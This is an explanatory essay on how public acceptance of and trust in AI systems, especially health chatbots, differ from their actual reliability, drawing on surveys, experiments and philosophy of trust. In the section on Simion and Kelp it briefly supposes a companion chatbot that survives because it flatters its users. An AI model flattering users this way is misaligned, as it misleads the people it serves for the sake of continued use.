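# When Public Acceptance of AI and Its Reliability Diverge

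## What do acceptance, trust, reliance and reliability mean?

Researchers in psychology, engineering, philosophy and law study trust in artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the research starts from a practical worry that people can put too much faith in an AI system that often fails, or reject one that works well. Either mistake can do harm, and the two need opposite remedies. To tell which mistake someone is making, we have to distinguish between several things that people usually call "trust".

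Many people now ask chatbots for health advice, for example. PBS describes an assistant principal named Wilson, who sometimes works 70-hour weeks. She regularly uses ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to decide whether an ailment needs a doctor or can wait. "I just don't necessarily have the time," she said of problems that feel minor.

Acceptance is Wilson's willingness to use the chatbot for this purpose at all, whatever her reasons. It also includes willingness to have someone else, such as a hospital, use a system on her. People accept AI for some tasks and not for others. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) describes an October 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which about 78 percent of Americans were open to AI translating information for patients. Majorities were also content for AI to book appointments and refill prescriptions, but people still wanted a human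 to make the diagnosis.

Trust is an attitude. Wilson trusts the chatbot if she expects its advice to be sound and is therefore willing to bear the consequences if it is not. Her remark about time gives her reason for using the chatbot but does not show whether she trusts it.

Reliance is behaviour. Wilson relies on the chatbot when she stays at work because it answered that she could. Doing nothing can also be reliance. In July 2026 a Florida man who had suffered a pulmonary embolism sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to Tanatarova, he alleges that the chatbot's advice discouraged him from getting treatment and that he nearly died as a result. If that is true, he relied on ChatGPT by not seeking care.

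A system's reliability is how often it does a stated task correctly under stated conditions, and it can vary a lot with both the task and the conditions. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave ten written medical scenarios to three large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases but chose the right course of action, on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, in only 56.3 percent. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use either one of the models or whatever they would normally use at home. People with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent, no better than people without one. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers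 examined closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information.

Those models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots, but the distinction they illustrate still holds. The same models had very different success rates depending on the task and on who was using them, so the question "is it reliable?" has no answer for Wilson until she specifies the task and the user.

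### Relying without trusting, and trusting without relying

People often act on AI advice for reasons other than trust. In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese report a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 US adults from late 2025. Among those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 33 percent trusted the information, 34 percent distrusted it and the rest did neither. Only 4 percent strongly trusted its accuracy, but 14 percent said it had led them to skip a visit to a doctor or other provider.

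These figures do not show how many of the people who skipped a visit also distrusted the advice, so they cannot be used to count those who relied on AI without trusting it. Some people had turned to AI for reasons that have little to do with trust. Sixteen percent did so because they could not reach a provider, and 14 percent because they could not pay for a visit. In households earning under $24,000 a year, 32 percent did so because they could not pay.

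KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found more trust among users than Gallup did. Of those who had asked AI about their physical health in the past year, 69 percent trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information. The difference may come largely from the questions, since Gallup's respondents could say that they neither trusted nor distrusted AI. The surveys also covered different periods. KFF's findings on users' motives seem more informative. About 65 percent said that getting information quickly was a major reason for turning to AI. Only 18 percent said that a major reason was that the information was as reliable as a healthcare provider's, though most said this was at least a minor reason.

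In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students and found both reliance without trust and trust without reliance. One student called AI "terrible at math" but relied on it anyway, saying, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Another trusted the knowledge of human teaching assistants but avoided them so as not to bother them. Pal and colleagues argue that students' trust depends on how competent they judge a source to be, while their reliance depends on convenience, anonymity and fear of embarrassment. The interviews show that trust and reliance can each occur without the other, but eight students are too few to show how often this happens or that the two are independent in general.

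*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the field's standard definition of trust, which is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person faces uncertainty and is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or a person. Someone who already knows the answer, or who has nothing to lose, therefore has no need of trust.

Lee and See place trust in a sequence borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Others have defined trust as an intention or as the behaviour itself. If trust is the behaviour itself, everyone who switches on an autopilot counts as trusting it, including those who did so only because they were overworked. If trust is an attitude, an operator can trust a machine and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or can trust it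 but find that engaging it takes more effort than it is worth.

Some philosophers argue that people can only rely on AI, much as they rely on a chair, because trust requires a partner with motives or commitments. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, reply that even if these philosophers are right, people may still treat AI as something they can trust. In one study they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Treating AI as trustworthy helps explain what people do with a chatbot's advice, whether or not it is trust in the philosophers' sense.

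### From the system to the person's behaviour

Everett and colleagues set out a chain with four parts:

1. Actual trustworthiness: the characteristics that make a system worthy of trust.
2. Perceived trustworthiness: a person's impression of those characteristics.
3. Trust: the person's willingness to rely on the system under uncertainty.
4. Trusting behaviour: what the person then does, such as following advice or handing over a task.

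In the simplest case, a chatbot gives sound advice on minor ailments, and Wilson notices this, comes to trust the chatbot, and stays at work when it advises her to, though each of these steps can fail.

Her impression may not match the system, because people form impressions from a few cues. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, two participants sent a model very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care. Neither could have known from a single conversation how unstable the advice was. Another participant justified a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Showing people a system's inner workings may not help, since Everett and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether this raises trust.

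A person can also think a system is capable and still not trust it. Everett and colleagues separate performance trust, the belief that a system works, from moral trust, the belief that it is ethical and sincere. Autonomous weapons could in principle be more efficient than soldiers, but people strongly distrust them, largely because they see them as less moral. Temperament also matters, since two people with the same opinion of a chatbot's ability may differ in how readily they trust anything.

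People's behaviour towards AI does not always match how much they say they trust it. Some people avoid systems they say they trust because new technology makes them anxious or the stakes seem high. In a cross-cultural study that Everett and colleagues cite, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. Everett and colleagues therefore warn policymakers not to treat use of AI as evidence that the public trusts or accepts it.

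In practice, the middle of the chain is hard to observe. Many questionnaires combine statements about the system ("The system is reliable") and statements about the respondent ("I am confident in the system") into one score, which hides any gap between the two. Papers also use different terms for similar ideas. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes "perceived", "demonstrated" and "actual" trust, where demonstrated trust concerns how well the system performs and actual trust is close to what Everett and colleagues call trustworthiness. Readers therefore have to check whether "actual trust" refers to a person's attitude or a property of the system.

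### Misuse and disuse

The two failures of reliance are usually called misuse and disuse, terms that come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or under-use of automation. In current debates on AI, "misuse" more often means using a system to do harm, but Parasuraman and Riley's term implies no bad intent.

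Lee and See give examples of both. A navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of their potential benefit.

Disuse often begins with false alarms, which can outnumber true ones when faults are rare. Suppose a fault is present in one of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1 percent of the checks where nothing is wrong. Over 1,000 checks it will sound about 11 times, and about 10 of those alarms will be false. The device is right in 99 percent of checks, yet an operator who has learned to ignore it will be right about most of its alarms and will miss the real fault. Designers who set the alarm without considering how rare the fault is make this disuse likely.

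Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" to describe designers' and managers' automation of a task without due regard for the effect on human performance. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so a user's error may result from a designer's or manager's earlier decision.

Crossing trust with reliability gives four cases:

| | The system is reliable at the task | The system is not reliable at the task |
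|---|---|---|
| The person trusts it | A patient trusts a chatbot to put a lab report into plain words, which it does well | Over-trust: a ship's crew leaves the course to a faulty navigation system |
| The person does not trust it | Under-trust: mill operators reject controllers that would have helped them | A patient doubts a chatbot that often misjudges emergencies, and calls a doctor |

The table simplifies the facts. Lee and See drew trust and capability as two continuous scales, with a diagonal line where they match, over-trust above the line and distrust below it. How reliable a system needs to be also depends on the task. Being right nine times in ten may be enough for choosing a recipe but not for deciding whether to stay in bed or call an ambulance. The top left cell also groups a patient whose trust would fall if the chatbot got worse, which is warranted trust, with one who would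 trust any chatbot.

Under-trust can be as dangerous as over-trust. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) point out in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* that in medicine, rejecting a safe and reliable system can cause harm. Still, a high trust score is not good in itself. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) surveyed people about police facial recognition and payment by face, and they treat the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of over-trust. That warning seems sensible, but the answer only places a person in a row of the table, and finding the column requires evidence about the system.

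Over-trust and over-reliance can also occur separately. The student with no other help at 2 AM may follow wrong answers without trusting them much, and lowering that student's trust further would change little. Pal and colleagues likewise suggest that designers may not curb over-reliance by improving accuracy or explanations when people use AI for its accessibility and privacy.

### Trust in what?

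Someone can trust a single answer, the system that gave it, the system's maker or the maker's overseer without trusting the others. Wilson might doubt the answer ChatGPT gave her today about a rash but think it generally good on minor ailments. She might think well of ChatGPT but not want OpenAI to hold her medical history. She might also have no confidence in the public bodies that are supposed to oversee such companies.

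People can be willing to use an AI system while doubting what its maker will do with their data. In KFF's poll, 41 percent of those who used AI for health had uploaded personal medical information such as test results. Of those who had, 65 percent were worried about the privacy of that information.

People judge different objects of trust on different grounds. Lee and See cite workplace research in which trust in a supervisor depended on perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, while trust in the organisation depended on whether employees felt supported and fairly treated. Similarly, they note that a person may trust an automated system as a whole or only one of its modes. Trust in a whole system can mislead people when it does some tasks better than others, as with a chatbot that explains lab results well but judges emergencies badly.

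People can also trust a system they don't understand because they trust whoever oversees it. Lee and See observe that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. Haritz and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the case when they argue that a perfectly safe system will meet either blind acceptance or blanket rejection if nobody concerned understands it. Some questionnaires on trust in AI cover this kind of trust, including one used by Beltrão and colleagues that measures "structural assurance", the belief that legal, contractual or physical safeguards stand behind a technology. Such trust is justified only to the extent that the safeguards work.

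Confidence in the overseers of AI is distinct from confidence in the state. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) compared Denmark and Romania, the EU countries with the highest and lowest use of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In 2025, 48.4 percent of Danes aged 16 to 74 had used it in the previous three months, against 17.8 percent of Romanians. In spring 2026, 67 percent of Danes and 25 percent of Romanians tended to trust their national parliament. Yet Romanians trusted AI more than Danes did, averaging 4.1 against 3.8 on a seven-point scale, and rated the safeguards around it as more adequate, at 4.2 against 3.7.

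In the online panels, 56 percent of Romanians held a degree, compared with 45 percent of Danes, so the small Romanian lead in trust may reflect who answered. The difference in education less easily explains why Denmark had no large lead. Lucau and colleagues also cite a statistical model of pooled answers from many countries, in which confidence in the developers and regulation of AI was much more strongly linked to trust in AI (a coefficient of 0.62) than knowledge and training were (0.11). Because the survey answers were given at one time, the model cannot show whether confidence in the rules makes people trust AI or whether people who like AI think better of its rules.

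## Is an AI system trustworthy because people accept it or because it deserves their trust?

In Lucau and colleagues' survey, Romanians trusted AI slightly more than Danes did. Whether this is evidence of how trustworthy AI is in either country depends on what "trustworthy" means. On the acceptance-based conception, a system is trustworthy when the people concerned accept or trust it, so a good survey comes close to showing whether it is trustworthy. On the warrant-based conception, a system is trustworthy when it has properties that make trust in it well founded, so someone has to examine the system to find out.

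### The case for acceptance

Few researchers state outright that an AI system is trustworthy because people accept it. More often they assume it, drawing on respected research into why people adopt software and which risks they tolerate.

Fred Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, wanted to predict which office programs people would use. His technology acceptance model explains use by two beliefs, that a program will improve one's work and that using it will take little effort. He tested questionnaires about these beliefs on 152 users of four programs, including an email system and a file editor. Perceived usefulness correlated at 0.63 with how much people said they used a program in his first study, and at 0.85 with how much they expected to use one in his second. The correlations for ease of use were lower, at 0.45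 and 0.59. Davis did not measure whether the programs improved anyone's work, and he did not need to for his purpose, because a program can't help people who don't use it.

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, Chauncey Starr (1969) inferred which risks people accept from their behavior rather than their stated opinions. He compared the death rates of activities such as driving, flying and hunting with estimates of their benefits, and assumed that society had reached a tolerable balance by trial and error. He concluded that, for a similar benefit, people accept risks they choose that are roughly 1,000 times greater than risks imposed on them. On this reasoning, a new technology is acceptable if it is no more dangerous than what people already live with for a comparable gain. Starr acknowledged that such records show what is traditionally acceptable, which may not be what is best.

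Psychologists have a different reason to concentrate on perception. They want to explain behaviour, and people will avoid an excellent system if it looks shoddy to them. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer et al., 1995) explained trust between people at work by how trustworthy they seem to one another. Some philosophers come close to the same position about AI. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) attributes to Mark Coeckelbergh the view that all that matters is whether the person trusting an AI believes it has the capacity to be trusted, even if it does not.

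None of this research was meant to define trustworthiness, but it is tempting to treat acceptance as trustworthiness because acceptance is easy to measure, as even critics such as the philosopher Onora O'Neill admit. Her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* mentions an Ipsos MORI poll in which 90 percent of British respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18 percent trusted journalists to. Anyone with a moderate amount of money can commission such a poll, but finding out how truthful doctors and journalists actually are would be far harder.

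Judging a system by whether people accept it also leaves the judgment to those who will live with its mistakes. This matters most where experts have no technical answer. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) point out in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that several formal measures of fairness each capture a different part of what people mean by the word, and that no system can satisfy all of them. An engineer cannot tell from the data which measure a credit-scoring system ought to meet, so there is a good case for asking the applicants, even if public refusal turns out to have no special authority of its own.

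### The case for deserved trust

O'Neill thinks that polls of trust measure the wrong thing. They record attitudes towards whole classes of people or institutions, and people can hold such attitudes regardless of the evidence. But a judgement about a particular case can be wrong. Someone may have little trust in bank managers in general and still have good reason to trust one of them.

How much people trust something also does not show how trustworthy it is. O'Neill considers the advertiser's claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong, and answers that they "jolly well can". Looking at what other people wear is a good way to find out what is in fashion, because fashion consists in what people wear, but whom they trust is a poor guide to who deserves trust. Her examples include the investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff and the parents who refused a sound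 measles vaccine for their children.

The biscuit example seems slightly unfair to the buyers. If 50,000 people keep buying a biscuit, that is decent evidence that it tastes good, because each of them can tell, but poor evidence about what it does to their arteries. Acceptance is informative to the extent that users notice failures and can stop using the product. Davis's office workers could see whether their email program worked, but the people in Bean and colleagues' experiment who described the same brain haemorrhage and received opposite advice could not see that anything was wrong.

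In a 2013 talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill calls wanting more trust a "stupid aim" and says that "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim." To judge where to place trust, she would ask whether the other party is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. She might trust a schoolteacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. So nobody can rebuild other people's trust for them. One can only be trustworthy and give them evidence they can use, as a shop does when it takes back socks without asking questions and so makes itself vulnerable to its customers.

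O'Neill was talking about people and institutions. Jacovi and colleagues give a more exact account for AI, which starts from a "contract": the behaviour that a user expects of a system, such as making correct predictions or keeping data private. For a person, a system and a stated contract, they define three things:

- The system is trustworthy to the contract if it is capable of keeping it.
- The person trusts the system to keep the contract if they believe it is capable of doing so and accept being vulnerable to what it does.
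- That trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it.

Under the third definition's test, a person's trust is warranted if changing how well the system keeps the contract would change that trust, and unwarranted if it would not. A user who trusts a model because its interface looks good will often be right, since developers with large budgets tend to build both better interfaces and better models. But this trust is unwarranted, because it would stay the same if the model got worse and the interface did not change.

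The contract has to be explicit because a system can fulfill one contract and violate another. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that answers yes-or-no questions correctly half of the time, which is no better than tossing a coin. If the model is mostly right about one group of loan applicants and mostly wrong about another, a user who knows this pattern has good reason to trust it about the first group, even though its overall accuracy is still poor.

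A contract can also require so little that a bad system easily meets it. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) discuss a cancer-diagnosis system that cannot recognise the simplest tumours because its designers left that ability out. The system works exactly as planned, yet nobody would call it as trustworthy as a normal one. They therefore argue that a trustworthy AI has a strong disposition to meet the obligations that come from its function.

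An artefact can get one function from its designer's intentions and another from a history of success. Knives, for example, are still around because earlier knives cut things. Where the two functions conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the one that comes from history. Cancer-diagnosis systems exist because they find tumours, so one that misses simple tumours fails its obligations even if it works exactly as designed. This account also helps make sense of the long lists of virtues in corporate and government guidelines, which Simion and Kelp criticise for not explaining why some properties are included and others are not. A credit-scoring system has an obligation to provide explanations because people need to know how to improve their scores. A diagnostic system may have less of an obligation to provide them if few patients could understand them.

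The appeal to history has two awkward consequences. The first system of a new kind has no record of success, so only its designers' intentions can set the standard, and the problem of bad design returns. A system can also survive for the wrong reason. If a companion chatbot survives because it flatters its users, then flattery would seem to be its function, and a better flatterer would be a more trustworthy chatbot. Simion and Kelp could reply that only real benefits count, but they would then need an account of benefit that does not depend on what people keep using. Otherwise, trustworthiness would again depend on acceptance.

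Even with the right standard, somebody has to find out whether a system meets it. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, compare two ways of doing so. The more popular is transparency, which means looking at how the system reaches its outputs. For a complicated model, this often involves a second program that explains the first. But the second program may be mistaken or slanted too, so it needs checking, perhaps by a third, and so on. The alternative is computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek proposed in 2018. A reliable algorithm, in their sense, is one that produces scientifically valuable outputs more often than not, and people can have good reason to believe its outputs without opening it up. Their reasons come from indicators of reliability:

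- technical performance, including how developers validated the system and handled its data;
- scientific practice, including the theories and findings that went into it;
- acceptance of the system and its outputs by scientists and others after debate.

The last indicator lets a warrant-based account count acceptance, but only acceptance that people have reached by arguing. Durán and Pozzi's example is baricitinib, a drug that BenevolentAI's system identified as a candidate treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that it could increase herpes infections in certain patients. The team using the system agreed and urged caution in giving the drug to those patients. Such agreement is evidence because the objectors could have won the whole argument.

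Durán and Pozzi acknowledge two problems. A diagnostic system that tells one cancer patient they are healthy still counts as reliable overall, but it is unclear whether doctors may keep relying on it as before. Researchers will also rarely have every relevant indicator, so the few they have may count for too much. One could add that "more often than not" is a very low standard for medicine. A standard suited to the task would have to come from elsewhere, such as Jacovi and colleagues' contract.

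### Is it enough that the system works?

"Well-founded trust" can mean that the system is in fact reliable, or that the person trusting it has good evidence that it is. These usually go together, but not always. Durán and Pozzi mention Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification before a court found her guilty of fraud. Her patients presumably had the same evidence that most patients have: she worked as a psychiatrist and other people treated her as one. Their trust was therefore well founded if that requires only good evidence, but not if it requires that she was in fact reliable.

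I doubt that only one of these readings can be correct, because they help with different decisions. We can judge whether the patients were careless by looking at the evidence they had, and they do not seem to have been. But that evidence is irrelevant to whether Alemi should have been treating anyone.

Jacovi and colleagues' definition falls between the two. The user need not be able to give reasons for trusting the system, but the system's quality must cause that trust. It can do so directly, when a user follows the system's reasoning and finds it sound, or indirectly, through an expert's opinion, the system's record in use or its test results. In the indirect case, they argue, the user is really trusting the evaluation, which is only worth trusting if its cases resemble the ones the user will bring. So a patient can have warranted trust in a system they know nothing about if somebody competent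 has checked it and would have reported any problems.

Taken literally, the causal test is easy to pass. Even people who chose a chatbot for its appearance would soon stop trusting it if it started answering in gibberish. It makes more sense to treat warrant as a matter of degree and ask how small a decline in the system's performance would lower a person's trust. Jacovi and colleagues move in this direction when they propose measuring how much trust changes after someone alters the model.

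### Three cases

The differences between these views are easiest to see when trust and reliability have come apart.

| | Acceptance | Warrant as fact | Warrant as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty system charms the public | The system is trustworthy | The system does not deserve trust | Trust is unfounded, unless the public had good but misleading evidence |
| A user trusts a good system by luck | The system is trustworthy | The system deserves trust | The user has no good grounds |
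| A system is reliable but nobody can check it | It depends on whether people accept it | The system deserves trust | Nobody has good grounds |

A system that people accept because it is charming is the hardest case for the view that acceptance makes a system trustworthy. The case is realistic, since Jacovi and colleagues cite a study in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a clinical tool without significantly raising their accuracy. A defender of this view would probably reply that the doctors did not know this, and that only informed acceptance should count.

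Informed acceptance is a better standard, but it gives up much of what made acceptance attractive. The doctors didn't know how well the tool worked, and somebody must find that out, by the difficult methods that polling was supposed to replace, before asking them what they think. The public still has something to decide, because two people who know all of a tool's error rates may disagree about whether missed tumours are worse than false alarms. Acceptance can therefore help settle what a system ought to do, but not whether the system does it.

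By Starr's reasoning, time should expose a faulty system. This is plausible for cars, since people notice crashes and officials count them. It is less plausible where a failure looks like success to the person affected, as with Alemi, whose career lasted two decades.

Trust can be unwarranted even when the system is good. Suppose someone chooses a tax chatbot for its cheerful name, and it happens to be excellent. They get good advice and, as Jacovi and colleagues note, their unwarranted trust will not be betrayed. But they would also have trusted a bad chatbot with a cheerful name, and they would go on trusting this one after an update that made it worse. Jacovi and colleagues quote the psychologist Robert Hoffman on a more careful attitude to software. He is sure that his word processor can handle short documents, expects it to crash on long ones, and becomes wary of many functions each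 time an upgrade arrives.

A user's choice of a good chatbot may also owe less to luck than it seems. If the user picked it because a friend who is an accountant had tried it, the user may know no more about tax than before, but the friend would probably have said so if the chatbot had been bad. Secondhand trust can be warranted when someone in the chain of recommendations has an opinion that depends on how well the system works.

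The reliable system that nobody can check may be one whose inner workings nobody can follow. In that case, O'Neill and Durán and Pozzi both describe other ways to judge it. People who know little about computers still buy them sensibly by looking at the specification, the brand and the guarantee. Scientists can likewise test an opaque model, follow its record and argue over its results.

Suppose, however, that there are no tests, no record and no experts who could tell a right answer from a wrong one. The system may still be reliable, and so deserve trust in the factual sense, but people deciding whether to use it couldn't distinguish it from an unreliable one. If they trusted every such system, they would trust unreliable ones too. People who refuse the reliable system are under-trusting it, by definition, but they haven't made a mistake. People who reject a good doctor out of prejudice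 have made one, and such prejudice is Durán and Pozzi's main explanation of why the trustworthy aren't trusted. "Under-trust" describes a gap between trust and trustworthiness, and whether anyone is to blame for the gap depends on what evidence they could have had.

It is therefore better to call a system trustworthy when it deserves trust than when people accept it. Whether it deserves trust depends on how reliable it actually is, while the available evidence helps determine whether it is reasonable for people to rely on it. Designers who want well-founded trust have to provide both reliability and usable evidence of it, because without that evidence people have to guess whether the system is reliable.

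### Can anything but a person be trustworthy?

The philosophers who hold that people can only rely on AI reject the question, because they think AI is not the kind of thing that can deserve trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates the difference between trust and mere reliance with an example from Katherine Hawley. If I count on you to bring me lunch but you haven't committed to bringing it, I am only relying on you. If we eat together regularly, and you have told me your plans and heard how much I look forward to them, I may reasonably feel betrayed when you bring nothing, whereas I would have no grounds to feel betrayed by a light bulb that failed.

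Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, who want to answer the objection, set it out in three steps:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, goodwill or moral obligations towards the person who trusts it.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. Therefore, AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

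Ryan argues that AI systems can be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, because neither word applies to them. He considers the main theories of trust. AI can meet the requirements of the "rational" theory, since it can inspire confidence, be competent and leave people vulnerable. But Ryan thinks this theory describes reliance rather than trust, because it leaves out why the trusted party acts. The theories that require goodwill or a moral commitment exclude AI. In *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, Hatherley likewise argues that AI systems can be reliable but not trustworthy.

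*Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022) reports Joanna Bryson's view that trust exists only between peers, and that people and AI are not peers. She also holds that we should trace damage back to the humans behind a system, as we do with cars. If people talk of trusting the AI, its makers may try to escape liability by pointing to its autonomy. Freiman shares this concern but expects the phrase "trustworthy AI" to stay in use whatever philosophers say.

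Most of the replies attack the first step. Simion and Kelp observe that we can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and answer yes or no, without first studying the car's psychology. Ryan would presumably say that people who ask this are asking about reliability. Ordinary usage seems unlikely to settle the dispute, because people use the word "trust" loosely enough to say they trust a bathroom scale.

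Zanotti and colleagues think the debate has reached a stalemate for this reason, and ask instead what the notion of trustworthy AI is for. They propose that trust in AI and trust in people are separate notions with a shared core. In both, reliability is necessary but not enough, and trust offers some assurance to someone who is vulnerable. The additional assurance comes from things like goodwill in people, and from features such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy in AI. Since a system can have these features without having a mind, the second step of the argument no longer matters.

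This seems to be a legitimate way to use the word, but their reasons for preferring it to "reliance" are less convincing. They point to skin-cancer detectors that do worse on dark skin. This serious failing is also a failure of reliability for patients with dark skin, and anyone who specifies the task and the users will find it. They also say that "reliance" can hardly capture risk and vulnerability. But one of their own examples of reliance is a seat belt, and someone who needs a seat belt to work is very vulnerable.

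Bryson's worry, on the other hand, does not depend on what trust is. Whether calling a system trustworthy helps its makers escape blame depends on how courts, companies and the public behave. Someone could share her concern and still think that AI can be trustworthy in the full sense. They could also call AI systems trustworthy while holding their makers responsible, as Bryson wants. In a proposal by Philip Nickel that Durán and Pozzi describe, a doctor who leaves part of a decision to an AI system expects it to work as it ought to, while its developers are obliged to make sure that it does.

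Even if Ryan is right that we should speak only of relying on AI, the contrast between acceptance and warrant would barely change, because the fact that people rely on a system would still not show that they should. A public can rely on a faulty system, a user can rely on a good one by luck, and a system can be reliable without anyone being in a position to know it. Jacovi and colleagues' test also still applies, since we can ask whether people would rely on a system less if it got worse.

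Complaints would need to be worded differently. If a chatbot misleads a patient, the patient can be disappointed in the chatbot but can accuse only the company of betrayal, for instance if the company knew of the fault and kept quiet. O'Neill's question about honesty would then be for developers and regulators, while her questions about competence and reliability would apply to the system too.

People object to some AI systems even when they work. Durán and Pozzi discuss a neural network that reportedly sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals with about 95 percent accuracy. They accept for the sake of argument that it is reliable, but still deny that a judge could trust it, because sentencing someone for the shape of their nose would violate that person's rights. Someone who speaks only of relying on AI can agree, but has to say separately that no court should give a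 machine this task. The EU's expert group on AI instead included such demands in its definition of "trustworthy", which made accuracy one requirement among many.

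## How can one measure whether trust matches reliability?

A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors rely too much on an AI system needs two facts about each case: whether the system was right, and whether the doctor went along with it. With enough cases, it can work out two rates:

- Over-reliance is the share of the system's wrong outputs that people follow.
- Under-reliance is the share of its right outputs that people override.

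Suppose the system misreads 20 of 200 scans and the doctors accept 12 of those mistakes. Over-reliance is then 60 percent. If they also reject 18 of the 180 correct readings, under-reliance is 10 percent. The hospital should report the two rates separately, because a warning that makes doctors more suspicious of every reading could lower over-reliance and raise under-reliance. Neither rate can be calculated from a file of complaints or accidents alone, because both also depend on the cases that went well.

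### Why agreement and questionnaires are not enough

Agreement is easier to measure because it doesn't require knowing who was right. In the hospital above, doctors agreed with the system on 174 of 200 scans, or 87 percent. The rate would have been the same if they had accepted all 20 of its mistakes and rejected 26 correct readings, which would be much worse. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* covers 22 experiments that measured more than agreement, and leaves out several that measured only accuracy, agreement or changes of mind.

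Agreement can rise because people's judgement is getting worse. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) asked 121 people to decide on loan applications with the help of an AI that was wrong about 4 of 12. Participants who also saw the AI's predictions of profit or loss tended to follow its recommendations more often, especially the wrong ones. A lender who tracked only agreement would have considered this a success, though the effect is uncertain because this was a pilot study.

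Asking people how much they trust a system gives a rough idea of what they will do. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, stated trust had a correlation of 0.425 with following the AI's advice, which accounts for about 18 percent of the variation between participants. Participants who trusted the AI less used the underlying evidence more. One of them explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

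Trust ratings can also stay the same while a system's reliability changes. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had people judge whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, with a second opinion from an automated aid. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 percent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 percent for the other. Every ten trials, participants rated how far they could trust the aid, and the ratings did not change significantly in either group. But when the aid contradicted them, people whose aid was improving became more inclined to adopt its answer, and people whose aid was deteriorating became less inclined to do so. The effect was modest, since only the difference between the two trends was statistically clear.

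A trust score also needs to be compared with a measure of the system's reliability. Beltrão and colleagues propose score ranges based on responses from 938 people who had watched short videos about facial recognition, but nobody measured how accurate the systems in the videos were.

### A hundred cases

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right, and a user follows 90 of its answers and overrides the other ten. The user's rate of reliance matches the AI's accuracy, but the user's own accuracy depends on which ten answers they override.

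| What the user does | Right answers | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides ten answers at random | 82 on average | 90% | 10% |
| Always follows the AI | 90 | 100% | 0% |
| Overrides only the ten errors | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| Overrides ten right answers | 80 | 100% | 11% |

The figure of 82 comes from multiplying the rates. If the AI is right with probability *a* and the user follows it with probability *r*, regardless of whether it is right, the user is right with probability *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*). Here that is 0.81 from following right answers plus 0.01 from overriding wrong ones. This user would do better by accepting every answer, which would make them right with probability 0.9.

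A user's average trust in a system can match its reliability even when the user trusts the wrong answers. Jakubik and colleagues show that the range of possible outcomes is widest when people follow an AI exactly as often as it is right. If both rates are two thirds, the accuracy of people's final decisions could be anywhere from 33 to 100 percent.

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that monitors its users' trust. The program scores the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness, subtracts the second score from the first, and reports over-trust if the difference is too large. After 15 sessions on hiring, financial and legal tasks, they concluded that the difference between two overall scores is a poor criterion, and that the check should use the evidence behind the scores. For example, the trustworthiness score started from a general benchmark, which is weak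 evidence about how well the chatbot handles a particular employment dispute.

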